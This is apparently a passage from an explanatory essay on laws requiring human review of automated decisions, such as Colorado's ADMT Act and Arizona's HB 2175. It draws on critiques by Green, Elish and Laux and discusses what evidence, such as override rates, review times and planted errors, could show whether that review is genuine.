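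The presumption only determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. Enforcement is on hold because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

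### Review after a refusal

If a covered tool contributes to a refusal, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. A draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have also required the employer to explain the role of any human reviewer. A rejected applicant might learn that the software's score had counted as much as her interviewers' scores.

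She can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the Colorado General Assembly defined in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the job, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also know the output's purpose, its limitations, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, and must not "default to the system output". Staney reports that under the adopted rules the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist.

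The ban on AI help prevents the reviewer from using a second system that might simply agree with the first. But the definition doesn't require hiding the original output or the first manager's decision from the reviewer, so either could still anchor their judgment.

Employers owe this review only where it is "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the relevant factors, including possible harm to the person, cost and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence. The review also happens only if someone asks for it, and a rejected applicant may not think it worth the trouble.

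Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, applies when a health insurer plans to refuse a claim or a request to approve treatment on grounds that require medical judgement. The insurer's medical director must first review the refusal individually, must exercise independent medical judgement, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

This is a good design for catching wrongful refusals, because the review happens before the patient loses anything. It doesn't catch wrongful approvals, but those mainly affect the insurer. The word "solely" is the weak point, as it is in the GDPR. A director who reads the software's recommendation and then glances at the patient's file has used two sources, even if the recommendation determined the decision. The law requires independent judgement but doesn't specify whether the director must read the file first or how long that should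 take.

### Whether the laws demand the impossible

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that such laws wrongly assume officials can tell good outputs from bad ones and correct the bad ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and compares them with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggests that people often can't do either, because they follow wrong advice, reject right advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly.

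Green's more original claim is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making flawed algorithms look legitimate without making them safer. An agency that might have abandoned such an algorithm can adopt it because an official will check every output. If the algorithm then injures someone, the agency and the supplier can blame that official.

The experiments on automation bias support much of Green's case, but not the conclusion that human checks never work. In the screening trial ScreenTrustCAD, a radiologist who read mammograms without seeing the AI's results seems to have added about 6% to the cancers found. She had the whole mammogram and her own training, whereas an official who sees only a risk score has no comparable evidence or training. Green's criticism is strongest where a law lets such an official override the system but provides no information on which to base that decision.

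In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in such an official's position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the cooling water. Elish argues that blaming human error hides how much the plant's design contributed. She makes a similar point about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-over sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots suddenly had to fly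 by hand in confusing conditions, the situation Bainbridge had warned about.

Van den Hoven argued that a user who can't question a system shouldn't bear moral responsibility for its errors, but an employer or a court may hold her responsible anyway. The GDPR and Colorado's law reduce this risk by placing their duties on the organisation. The fine went to Uber rather than its fraud team. But the evidence that clears an organisation can count against its reviewer. If a hospital can prove that a radiologist had training, enough time and full authority to overrule the software, it will be harder for her to argue that a missed cancer wasn't her fault.

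Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable, but thinks institutions can allow for this. He borrows *institutionalised distrust* from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because democracies have elections, courts and divided powers in case officials fail. Laux proposes six principles for overseeing AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability before courts and transparency.

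Laux distinguishes overseers who lack competence from those with bad incentives, because the remedies differ. A doctor who works with medical AI needs to know both medicine and the software, while the auditor of that AI may need statistics more than a medical degree. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on one client's goodwill, but it also gives them less experience with that client's system, so he suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

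Collective decisions are meant to guard against both bad incentives and incompetence. A jury of twelve is harder to corrupt than a single juror, and people with different backgrounds may cancel out one another's biases. The draft Act gave no reason for its two-person rule for biometric identification, but Laux suggests that the rule may guard against bad incentives. A group can make up for incompetence only if its members make different mistakes.

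Laux and Green start from different positions, but both want institutional reform. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce experimental evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both for public approval. Laux supports the demand for evidence, but warns that it is easier to test whether oversight prevents deaths than whether it makes decisions fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires. He thought that interpreting the draft AI Act as requiring such tests would go too far. The final Act doesn't clearly require them either, so an organisation could satisfy it with overseers whose ability to catch errors nobody has measured.

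### Evidence a regulator could demand

Override rates are the easiest evidence to collect. Hennis suggests that reviewers should reach a different outcome from the system's often enough to prove that they really can. The trouble is that a low rate may mean either that the reviewers are careless or that the system is good, and a higher rate doesn't show that they are overriding the right outputs. Suppose that a system gets 10 of every 1,000 outputs wrong:

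| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides ten at random | 10 | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average |
| Examines every case well | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The last two reviewers have the same override rate, but only one of them is useful. If regulators treated 1% as proof of genuine review, an organisation could meet the target by telling staff to overturn an occasional decision. Colorado's rules allow an employer to cite a decision that contradicted the output, which is reasonable evidence about that decision but not about the others.

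Time per case is better evidence that a review was false than that it was genuine. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the reviewer approved the output after 20 seconds, she didn't read it. But a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it, and one who reads for ten minutes with the score in mind may still be anchored to it. Regulators could also compare staff numbers with the volume of decisions, which doesn't require individual logs. Three full-time reviewers who handle 6,000 decisions a month have less than five minutes for each, even if they do nothing else. Staney observes that employers bought hiring tools to save recruiters' time, so that saving may now count against them.

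Nearly all of these laws include authority to disagree, partly because an organisation can prove it with a job description. A more useful test is what happened to reviewers who used that authority, such as whether managers reversed their overrides or made them hard to justify. Even real authority means only that a reviewer could have changed the result. The doctor with the sepsis warning had authority but no responsible way to use it.

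Planting errors comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes. An organisation mixes outputs it knows are wrong with the real ones, then counts how many wrong and how many correct outputs the reviewers reject. It must remove the planted outputs before they affect anyone. It must also keep them rare, because reviewers who expect a test will search harder than usual, but having so few cases makes the measured catch rate imprecise.

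The planted errors must also resemble the system's real ones, including those nobody has thought of. This is feasible in breast screening, where hospitals have old mammograms of cancers that software missed. It is much harder in hiring, where no one knows how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. An employer could attach one applicant's score to another's file and see whether the manager notices. That would show whether she reads the files, but not whether she can tell when the software has underrated a good candidate.
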